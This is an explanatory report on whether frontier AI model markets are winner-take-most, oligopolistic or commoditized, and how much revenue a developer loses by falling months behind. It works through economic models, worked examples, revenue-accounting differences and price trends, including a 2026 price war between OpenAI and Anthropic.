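# Winner-take-most or commodity: how much revenue an AI developer loses by falling months behind

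## What does it mean for this market to be winner-take-most or commoditized?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) are the best-known companies selling access to such models, and Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them. Some of these competitors release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because the trained parameters are published. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only eight had offered the best model available at some price, up from two about three years earlier.

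Businesses that build software on a model usually send it requests through an API, an interface for programs, and pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Individual users mostly pay a fixed monthly subscription. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public), Anthropic describes its pricing as "pay-for-intelligence". It expects metered use to keep bringing in most of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

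Many customers buy models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft and never deal with the developer. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that this channel brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The same three companies invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and build rival models. Their catalogues also list competing models side by side. Microsoft's has more than 11,000 models, according to Javaid Sofi's 2026 essay in the economics publication ProMarket.

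How customers pay affects how quickly a developer loses revenue after losing its lead. A company on metered pricing can switch to a rival and reduce its spending with the developer the same day, unless it has committed to a minimum spend. A subscriber who loses interest still pays until the end of the month or year.

### Three shapes the market could take

In a winner-take-most market, the seller of the best product gets most of the revenue, as in internet search. In a commoditized market, rival products have become interchangeable, so sellers compete mainly on price and margins shrink. This happened to personal computers. Microsoft licensed its operating system to every manufacturer that wanted it, and the manufacturers, as Sofi recounts, ended up selling much the same machine and undercutting one another. A stable oligopoly falls between these two. A few sellers hold lasting positions and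 keep some power over their own prices, but none takes most of the revenue. Cloud computing looks like this today, with Amazon at about 28% of the market, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14% on Sofi's figures.

Much of the disagreement arises because calling models "interchangeable" can mean either that customers can easily switch between them or that they are equally good. If both are true, customers choose on price and the market is commoditized. If switching is easy but one model is plainly better at work that customers pay for, spending moves to that model, then moves again when a rival overtakes it. *Satya's Convenient Truth*, a newsletter essay by Ojha, makes this point against Microsoft, arguing that if any platform can plug in any model, the leverage returns to whoever has the best model at that moment. Such a market is winner-take-most, but the winner keeps changing, and a developer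 that is months behind does badly in it. Evidence that customers can switch easily therefore does not by itself show that a developer loses little revenue by falling behind.

### Lag, lag penalty and the flywheel

A developer's lag is the number of months by which its best available model trails the best model on the market. A finished but unreleased model does not shorten the lag, so a developer can fall behind by delaying a release or stopping a training run over safety concerns, without being any worse at research.

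The lag penalty is the share of its revenue that a developer loses because of a given lag, compared with having kept level:

lag penalty = 1 − (revenue with the lag ÷ revenue had it kept level)

If a developer earns $7 billion over six months but would have earned $10 billion had it not fallen behind, its penalty is 30%. Nobody observes the $10 billion, which is why estimates of the penalty differ so much. The penalty also depends on the period measured. A 30% penalty over six months may shrink to a few per cent over three years if customers return once the developer catches up, but it may not shrink at all if they have settled elsewhere.

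The penalty for falling behind lasts beyond one year because of the revenue-to-compute flywheel, in which revenue pays for computing power, computing power trains better models, and better models earn more revenue. Sales lost to a lag leave less money for training the next model, which can lengthen the lag and lose more sales. Long contracts for computing power make this worse, because the developer owes the money while its customers remain free to leave (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has privately questioned whether the company can fund its future computing contracts if revenue does not accelerate, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. A developer considering holding back while others do not therefore needs to know how much revenue it would lose.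 If a few months' lag costs most of its revenue, holding back alone is very expensive and may leave it unable to catch up. If the lag costs little, savings or investors' money can cover the difference.

### Prices, shares and profits

Observers often treat falling prices, shifting market shares and shrinking profits as one development. Any of them can occur without the others.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Commoditization would produce a drop like this, but so would cheaper production. If the cost of serving a token falls as fast as its price, the seller's percentage margin stays the same. A lower price per token also doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot answering a question, and the OECD warns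 that the effective cost of using AI may rise as a result. If the price per token drops by 80% while a task comes to need ten times as many tokens, the customer pays twice as much for the task.

Market shares can shift with no change in price, because customers leave for a better product. In its account of spring 2026, Axios describes momentum passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic within a few months. It credits better models and a popular coding tool, and does not mention price cuts.

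Profits can shrink while prices hold and sales rise, if costs rise faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew but its operating profit turned into a loss, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to buying that compute. A market is commoditized only if prices fall faster than costs because customers can get the same thing elsewhere, so testing for commoditization requires data on margins and switching as well as prices.

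Because this market is growing several-fold a year, a developer's revenue can grow quickly even when falling behind has greatly reduced it from what it could have been. Suppose, for illustration, that the market triples from $100 billion to $300 billion in a year, and that a developer with 40% of it falls behind and ends with 25%. Its revenue rises 88%, from $40 billion to $75 billion, although it has lost more than a third of its share. Had it kept level and held its 40%, it would have earned $120 billion, so the lag penalty is 37.5%. The developer may still be able to bear that penalty, since it has nearly twice as much money to spend on computing power as it had the year before, though its rivals' budgets will have grown faster.

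### Who expects which outcome

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the most prominent person whom commentators count among those who expect models to become interchangeable. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, published in June 2026, Nadella (2026) advised companies to build their own "learning loop" of data, tests and workflows, so that they could switch general-purpose models without losing what their systems had learned. He did not forecast in the essay that models would become interchangeable, and he worried instead that a few would capture all the value. He came closer to a prediction in a November 2025 interview, summarised in TeamDay's *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's AGI Strategy* (2025), where he spoke of a "winner's curse" in which model developers may win the race only for their models to become a commodity. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, was blunter,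 telling reporters for Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were already as good.

Microsoft has an interest in this outcome. Economists and strategists use the phrase "commoditizing your complement" for making something that customers buy alongside your product cheaper, so that they have more left to spend on your product. Sofi argues that Nadella's advice does this to models, for the benefit of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, which took in over $75 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking, but he adds that models behave differently and use different formats, so swapping one for another can require testing and rebuilding.

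Many investors and large buyers expect a few lasting sellers. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant developer would be the greater worry, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they were concentrating on offering staff more than one model. This expectation is partly self-fulfilling, because buyers who insist on a second supplier help keep one in business. It also partly fits the OECD's description of the current market as highly oligopolistic, with entry costs that keep the number of serious sellers small. But the OECD also finds that a developer stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, so the same sellers may last while their ranking changes.

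People who expect a runaway leader rely on feedback. A developer whose models do much of the research for their own successors could improve faster than its rivals, widen its lead and keep it, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus this way. On his reading, achieving recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, and it is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. This is his paraphrase of a legal document, and a company's belief that it must keep up is a weaker claim than a forecast that one company will win. The OECD lists self-improving models and data feedback among the risks that could make today's contested leadership durable. If a developer does achieve recursive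 self-improvement, the record of rivals catching up within months will be a poor guide to what follows, and a lag that would have cost little revenue in 2025 could cost a great deal.

### What the revenue figures measure

The headline number for most AI developers is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's method is similar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a stated period, and in a fast-growing business it is much lower than run-rate revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic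 Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its booked revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, based on the figures in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Even if it earned revenue at the $81 billion rate for the whole last quarter, its booked revenue for the year would be about $53 billion.

Both measures distort the lag penalty. Annual booked revenue responds slowly because it includes the good months before the developer fell behind, so it can hide a three-month lag. Run-rate responds within weeks, but it multiplies the revenue from those weeks by 13, so a summer lull or one large customer's unusual month looks like a lasting change in the company's business.

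Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent developers, also book cloud sales differently, which makes their revenues harder to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross booking). OpenAI records only its own share (net booking), which The Decoder, citing The Information, put at 20% for sales through Microsoft's Azure. Accounting rules permit both, and the choice depends on which party is the principal in the sale and which is the agent, according to accounting professor Francine McKenna in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

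Estimates of the distortion differ. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. The prospectus suggests a larger reduction. Fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17% of that period's $16.3 billion in revenue. Taking 17% off the $65 billion run-rate that Axios reported in September leaves about $54 billion, still well above OpenAI's $40 billion. OpenAI's figure would also rise if it booked gross, but the size of that increase is not public.

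Gross figures for both companies would show where customers' money goes, and so who is winning share. Net figures come closer to what a developer has left to spend on its next model, which drives the flywheel. How revenue is booked can also create what looks like a lag penalty. If a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's own API to Azure, and the 20% share still applies, OpenAI's reported revenue from that customer falls from $100 to $20, even though the customer uses the same model as much as before.

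## What does economic theory predict for a seller whose model is months behind?

Economists usually start their analysis of price competition with an argument Joseph Bertrand published in 1883. In it, two firms make identical products at the same cost per unit, and customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper. If one firm charges more than that cost, the other can charge slightly less and take every customer. The undercutting stops only when both charge exactly what a unit costs, so two sellers are enough to remove all profit. For AI models, the relevant cost is that of running the model to answer a request, because the developer has already spent the training money by the time it sets a price and cannot recover it by turning customers away.

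In Bertrand's market, the purest form of commoditization, customers treat the products alike because they are identical, whereas a model that is six months behind is a different product from the best one.

### How a small quality gap can cost a laggard all its revenue

Suppose every business gains $10 when the best model completes a task and $9 when a model six months behind does, and running either model costs $1 per task. The laggard must charge at least $1 to avoid losing money, and at that price its customers come out $8 ahead. The leader can charge $1.99 and leave customers $8.01 ahead, so every customer buys from the leader. The lag penalty is 100%, even though the laggard's model is worth 90% as much to users.

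The size of the gap affects only how much the leader can charge. If the older model were worth $9.90 per task, the leader would have to charge just under $1.10, which is close to cost, as in a commoditized market, but it would still take the whole market.

Differences in running cost can reverse the result, because customers go to the seller whose model offers the most value above its running cost. If the best model cost $3 per task to run and the older one still cost $1, the laggard could leave customers $8 ahead per task by selling at cost, while the leader could leave them only $7 ahead. A developer with a less capable model may therefore lose nothing if its model is cheap enough to run.

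Real buyers are less uniform than Bertrand's model assumes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found open-weight models selling for 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. In Bertrand's model, the more expensive models would have no customers. Something other than measured intelligence must keep customers with the closed models, and it could also keep customers with a developer that has fallen behind.

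### What protects a laggard

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, distinguish vertical from horizontal differentiation. Products differ vertically if all customers would pick the same one at equal prices, and horizontally if customers would still disagree. The $10 and $9 models differ only vertically. If some customers prefer the older model's writing style, speed or fit with their coding tool, its seller keeps them even at the same price. Horizontal differences therefore let a developer without the best model keep charging more than cost. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that horizontal differentiation matters a great deal for AI developers, because new models arrive so often that nobody can always have the most capable one.

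Buyers also differ in how much quality they need. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each buyer has a minimum acceptable quality and buys only from a model that meets it. For a task with a low minimum, a better model adds nothing. Suppose customers have 60 easy tasks, worth $3 each whichever model does them, and 40 hard tasks, worth $10 each, that only the leader's model can do. Each task costs $1 to run. If the leader charges $10, it gets the 40 hard tasks and makes a profit of $360. To win the easy tasks as well, it would have to charge everyone less than $3, for a profit below $200. It therefore leaves the easy tasks to the laggard, which charges $3 and earns $180 in revenue.

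The laggard does better here than if its model had matched the leader's. Two identical sellers would have undercut each other to $1 on every task, and each would have taken in $50 with no profit. Shaked and Sutton describe a similar outcome in a model where firms decide whether to enter, then choose their quality, then set prices. Two firms enter, choose different qualities, and both make a profit. A lag can therefore soften price competition for both sellers, although this depends on whether equally matched sellers would compete prices down to cost.

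If the leader also sells a cheaper model, both sellers can do the easy tasks equally well, and the price of those tasks falls to $1. The laggard then takes in $30 if it gets half of them, but makes no profit. This case is closer to how developers behave. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into flagship, middle and economy tiers by price, and OpenAI sells models in all three. A "good enough" level therefore protects a laggard's sales better than its profits.

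Customers can also make up for a weaker model with engineering. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical paper on the market for these models, assumes that a business can raise a model's effective ability by giving it more reasoning steps, tools and context. Each addition helps less than the one before, while token use rises in proportion to the additions. A customer can therefore close a small quality gap at a modest extra cost, but closing a large one is expensive.

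Switching costs protect a seller that has fallen behind, even when its model is worse for every task. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the theory, say that a product has switching costs if customers buy it repeatedly and find it costly to move to another seller. A customer compares that cost with what it would gain while the other model stays better. If the leader's model is worth an extra $10,000 a month to a company, and moving costs $60,000 in testing and rewriting, the move pays only if the company expects the lead to last more than six months. If rivals usually catch up in three, it should stay. Switching costs therefore protect a seller more when rivals catch up quickly, because customers expect to gain less by moving.

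Farrell and Klemperer also explain that sellers compete hard for new customers, often with low introductory prices, and charge more once those customers would find it costly to leave. Sellers tend not to compete for each other's existing customers. When a seller must charge old and new customers the same price, having many existing customers gives it more reason to keep that price high than to cut it to attract new ones, so large shares tend to shrink. A developer that falls behind can likewise hold its price, keep most of its existing customers for a while and lose the new ones.

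How much revenue a seller loses by falling behind depends on where growth comes from. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 billion and their market triples in a year to $300 billion, with existing customers doubling their spending to $200 billion and new customers spending the other $100 billion. A laggard that keeps all its existing customers but wins no new ones earns $100 billion. It would have earned $150 billion by keeping level, so its lag penalty is 33% even though no customers left.

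Bertrand also assumed that the cheaper firm can serve everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) dropped this assumption in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. In their model, two firms with identical products build capacity, see how much the other has built, and then set prices. Each limits its capacity because building too much would push the price down. Prices end up the same as in Cournot's 1838 model, where firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. If the market price is *a* minus the quantity sold, and a unit costs *b*, Bertrand's price is *b* and Cournot's is (*a* + 2*b*) / 3. With *a* at $10 and *b* at $1, Bertrand's price is $1 and Cournot's is $4. Kreps and Scheinkman say that they do not mean to describe any actual industry, but the order of decisions resembles that in AI, where developers commit to data centers long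 before they know what a token will sell for.

A laggard can keep most of its revenue if the leader lacks the chips to serve everyone. In the earlier example, the leader's model is worth $10 per task and the laggard's $9. Suppose customers want 100 tasks done, and the leader has enough chips for 60 and the laggard for the other 40. Neither gains by cutting its price, since both already sell all they can, so the leader can charge $10 and the laggard $9. The laggard takes in $360. With an equally good model it would have charged $10 and taken in $400, so its lag penalty is 10%, compared with 100% when the leader could serve everyone. Zhang and Zhang add that limited capacity can help rivals even before the leader runs out of chips, because each extra request costs more to serve as its data centers fill up, and the leader raises its price. The protection ends when the leader gets more computing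 power.

### Why only a few sellers survive

In most industries a larger market supports more sellers, because more of them can cover their fixed costs. Shaked and Sutton showed that this is not always true when products differ in quality. They call a market a natural oligopoly if the number of sellers who can charge more than unit cost has an upper limit that neither market growth nor lower fixed costs can raise.

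The limit appears when the cost of serving a customer rises so slowly with quality that, if every product sold at its unit cost, all buyers would choose the best one. Competing sellers of the few best products push prices down until every buyer prefers either one of those products or buying nothing. A weaker product cannot win buyers at any price that covers its unit cost. New customers face the same prices and make the same choice. Shaked and Sutton expected this in industries where firms improve quality mainly through research and development or other fixed spending.

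Training a model is that kind of spending, and Du puts it at $1 million to $400 million per model, paid before the first sale. A developer with 100 million customers recovers $400 million at $4 each, while one with 10 million customers needs $40 each. As the market grows, the largest sellers can therefore afford to spend more on quality, which raises the amount a rival must spend to keep up. In *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure*, Shaked and Sutton (1987) argued that, under certain conditions on technology and consumer tastes, an industry stays concentrated however large the economy becomes.

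In *Product Quality and Market Size*, Berry and Waldfogel (2003) found this pattern in American cities of different sizes. Newspaper quality depends mostly on fixed costs, such as reporters' salaries, and larger cities had better newspapers but did not spread readers among many more of them. Restaurant quality depends mostly on costs that rise with each meal served, and larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the trade.

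Du's figures for AI models fit a market with few sellers whose shares are still changing. The four largest developers had about 95% of the market in early 2023 and 81% in early 2026, as newcomers took share. Du calls this a tight oligopoly. The theory of natural oligopoly predicts a limit on how many sellers can survive but not which ones will, so a developer that is months behind may be replaced by another while the number of sellers stays the same.

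Shaked and Sutton's limit applies only to sellers whose products are distinct and who charge more than unit cost. They point out that any number of firms can sell one identical, lower-quality product at cost. Open-weight models come close to this, because many hosting companies can sell the same model and undercut one another. The price a trailing developer can charge therefore depends on its lead over the best open-weight model as well as its distance from the leader. Once a free model matches the developer's own, its price falls towards running cost, leaving nothing to pay for training.

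The limit may not be strict for AI. It requires buyers not to differ too much in what they will pay for quality. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* describes a market where they differ enough that the number of sellers grows with the size of the market. People use AI models for everything from sorting email to research mathematics, so what they will pay for quality probably varies widely. The limit also weakens if better models cost much more to run, as models that reason at length before answering do, because some customers would then prefer a weaker model even if every seller charged only its running cost. Du doubts that reasoning is inherently expensive, since DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for its own.

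### A worked example

Most of these forces reduce the lag penalty without removing it, so it helps to have a formula that allows for partial losses. Economists often use the logit formula, which Zhang and Zhang apply to AI developers. Each customer scores every seller on quality and price, adds a personal preference that varies from customer to customer, and buys from the seller with the highest total. Call the part of the score that all customers share the seller's appeal, *V*. If the personal preferences follow a particular bell-like distribution, each seller's share of customers is

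share of seller *i* = e^(V of seller *i*) ÷ the sum of e^V over all sellers

where e is about 2.718. With only two sellers, the share of the weaker one is 1 ÷ (1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the difference in appeal between them. Two equal sellers have a *d* of zero and half the market each.

Suppose one of the two sellers falls behind, and each month of lag lowers its appeal by 0.1. After six months *d* is 0.6, e^0.6 is about 1.82, and its share is 1 ÷ 2.82, or 35%. If each month lowers its appeal by 0.5 instead, *d* is 3, e^3 is about 20, and its share is about 5%. The figures below assume the two sellers charge the same price and total spending does not change. They are illustrations, not estimates for any real developer.

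| Lag | Share if each month costs 0.1 | Lag penalty | Share if each month costs 0.5 | Lag penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 43% | 15% | 18% | 64% |
| 6 months | 35% | 29% | 5% | 91% |
| 12 months | 23% | 54% | 0.2% | over 99% |

In Zhang and Zhang's version of the formula, the monthly loss is roughly the rate at which the best model improves multiplied by how strongly customers respond to quality. If the best model's capability grows by 5% a month, a response of 2 gives a monthly loss of 0.1 and a response of 10 gives 0.5. A six-month lag therefore costs the seller more when progress is faster, even if customers' tastes are the same. Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can measure the two numbers separately with much confidence. The loss depends only on their product, which can in principle be estimated from sales data.

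The laggard can try to win customers back by cutting its price. Suppose that a 10% cut raises its appeal by 0.2. A seller with half the market would then gain about 10% more sales from a 10% cut, close to the short-run response that Demirer and colleagues estimated. If the laggard is six months behind and loses 0.1 of appeal for each month, a 30% cut raises its appeal by 0.6 and restores its share to 50%. But it earns 30% less per sale, so its lag penalty is 30%, almost the same as without the cut.

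The laggard's profits fall much further. If running the model costs 40% of the original price, its gross profit is 29% lower than if it had kept level without the price cut, and 50% lower with it. The cut recovers the developer's market share but leaves it less money for its next model. At 0.5 a month the cut helps even less. It raises the laggard's share only from 5% to 8% and leaves a lag penalty of 88%.

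Customers may respond less to price than this. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. If the laggard's customers behaved this way, the 30% cut would bring in almost no extra usage, and its lag penalty would rise to about half. But the study compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price, so Demirer and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to what one seller gains by cutting its price.

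The laggard's revenue also depends on how the leader responds. If the leader matches the 30% price cut, the laggard's share falls back to 35% at the lower price, and its revenue is about half of what it would have earned by keeping up with the leader at the old price. But a leader that wants more profit now may raise its price instead. Under Zhang and Zhang's pricing rule, a seller with a larger share charges a higher markup. If the leader raises its price by 10% and the laggard keeps its price unchanged, the laggard has 40% of customers instead of 35%.

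The example so far ignores switching costs by letting every customer choose again at every moment. Suppose instead that customers reconsider only a tenth of their spending each month, because of contracts and the work of moving. A developer that is six months behind, at 0.5 a month, then still has 29% of the market after half a year, compared with 5% without switching costs. If it then releases an equally good model, its customers return as slowly as they left, and after another six months it has only 39%. Switching costs slow both the loss and the recovery, so a developer's revenue can stay lower long after it has caught up.

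Zhang and Zhang also describe conditions under which the laggard never recovers. Customers' use of a model produces data that helps improve it. If this data adds to quality faster than it goes out of date, a small lead grows by itself until one seller has nearly the whole market. They derive this from assumptions about how models improve and do not show that real developers have passed this threshold.

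A six-month lag can therefore cost a developer almost nothing or almost everything, depending on four quantities. The monthly loss of appeal reflects how much buyers value extra quality. The speed of catch-up determines how long the developer stays behind the leader and ahead of the open-weight models. Switching costs determine how much spending can move during that time, and spare capacity determines whether the leader can serve the customers who want to leave. These quantities also interact. If rivals catch up quickly, customers have little reason to switch, and if the leader is short of chips, even customers who would gain from switching may be unable to.

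## How fast do prices fall, and for which models?

Three prices matter to a developer that falls behind, and they have moved differently since 2023. The price of a fixed capability is what the market charges for work that older models could already do. It limits what a lagging developer can charge, and it has collapsed. The price of the newest top model, which is what the leader can charge, fell and then rose again. The cost of a finished task is what the customer pays, which depends on both the number of tokens used and the price per token. It has dropped steeply for old kinds of work and risen for the hardest.

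### The price of a fixed capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, picks a milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a test of PhD-level science questions. It then finds the cheapest model that had matched that score at each later date and fits a line through the prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, counting three input tokens for every output token. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score at $0.12 per million. On the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across six standard tests of AI models, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the milestone, with a median of about 50-fold, or about 200-fold on data since January 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

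In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell much more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running a model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. The benchmarks tested science, mathematics and programming, and the data ran from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. When they included those models, the fall was almost half as large.

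The gap exists mainly because newer models, especially those that reason at length before answering, use more tokens per question, which offsets part of the fall in the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues also start a year later than Epoch AI, so they leave out the steep drop after GPT-4's launch, and they use nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

How fast the cost falls also depends on how good the model is. Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A developer that is a few months behind sells models near the top of the range, where prices drop fastest.

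Epoch AI has since begun measuring the cost per question as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 75% on the science test in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the 13-fold average.

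The decline also slowed over time. According to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, costs fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, equivalent to about 75-fold a year slowing to less than 5-fold. The article is unclear on whether the two years run from 2023 or from when a model first reached each score. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that a multiple-choice exam covers only part of what AI models can do.

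These series all track the cheapest model that meets a given standard, but many customers buy more expensive ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, using list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. It rates models' capability from benchmark scores, then estimates what a model of a given capability would have cost each month. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. An earlier OECD index, which covers more than text and code, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 58% a year, near the top of Zhu's range.

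Sellers cut the prices of models already on the market by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. The rest of the decline came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A developer can therefore become overpriced without changing its prices if a rival releases a better model. Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026, the half-year before that summer's price war.

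Zhu's figures use list prices and weight every model equally. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, prices fell about 95% a year when weighted by use, compared with 86% unweighted. Both rates are far above the market-wide 40% because the subset is small and Zhu used a different estimator for it, but they suggest that the most-used models became cheaper faster than the rest.

### The cost of a finished task

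The cost of work that models could already do can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly 3-fold in eight months, although GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much per token.

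Nobody has established whether the cost of a finished task is rising or falling across the market as a whole. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks and adjusted for quality in three ways, each starting in a different month. The cost rose 36% a year measured from April 2025, rose by more than 100% a year from September 2025, and fell 38% a year from March 2026. All three results are compatible with no change. Zhu published a per-task finding in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts date from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the calculation misses any change over time in how many tokens a model uses per task.

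The cost of getting the best available answer is rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading models through a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a record score from o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that bills are growing because models are doing bigger tasks. It estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as models improved. If Redwood is right, customers are spending more because they hand over bigger jobs, many of which only the newest models can do.

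### The price of the newest top model

The table gives list prices per million tokens for the most capable model that OpenAI or Anthropic sold widely at the time. The blended price counts three input tokens for each output token. The table leaves out versions that work longer on each question, such as o1-pro at $150 per million input tokens.

| Released | Developer | Model | Input | Output | Blended |
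|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $15.00 |
| November 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | $8 | $24 | $12.00 |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | $15 | $60 | $26.25 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
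| February 2026 | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | $10.00 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $5.63 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $11.25 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |

*Higher Performance, Lower Prices* gives GPT-4's launch price, and Du traces OpenAI's input prices from that launch to 2025. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists prices for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Prices since June 2026 come from Woolf's (2026) blog post *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, which dates each step of that year's price war.

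OpenAI's top price fell by about 90% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a brief jump when o1 introduced long reasoning, and then rose almost 6-fold in 13 months. Anthropic's fell by two-thirds between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.6 and then doubled. From GPT-4 to Astra, the net fall was 47% over three and a half years, or about 17% a year, whereas Roodman estimates that a fixed capability became 13 times cheaper each year. The top price rises when a developer introduces a larger kind of model and falls as that kind becomes ordinary.

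Du reached a similar conclusion with data to early 2026. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while for flagship models the fitted trend explained only 3% of the variation. Flagship prices appear steady partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if its input price is above $5, so a top model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the group. GPT-4o, at exactly $5, falls in the middle tier.

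### The 2026 price war

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes. The largest, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The smallest, Luna, cost $1 and $6, and Terra was in between. Four days later, Anthropic launched its mid-sized Sonnet 5 at an introductory $2 and $10, and on July 24 it released Opus 5 at $5 and $25. On July 30, five weeks after announcing GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%. On August 10, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, and on August 21, OpenAI lowered Sol's price to $4 and $20 for three months.

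Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released Astra two days later, both at $10 and $50. On September 22, within hours of each other, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Anthropic said that two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would follow within weeks. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price a week later.

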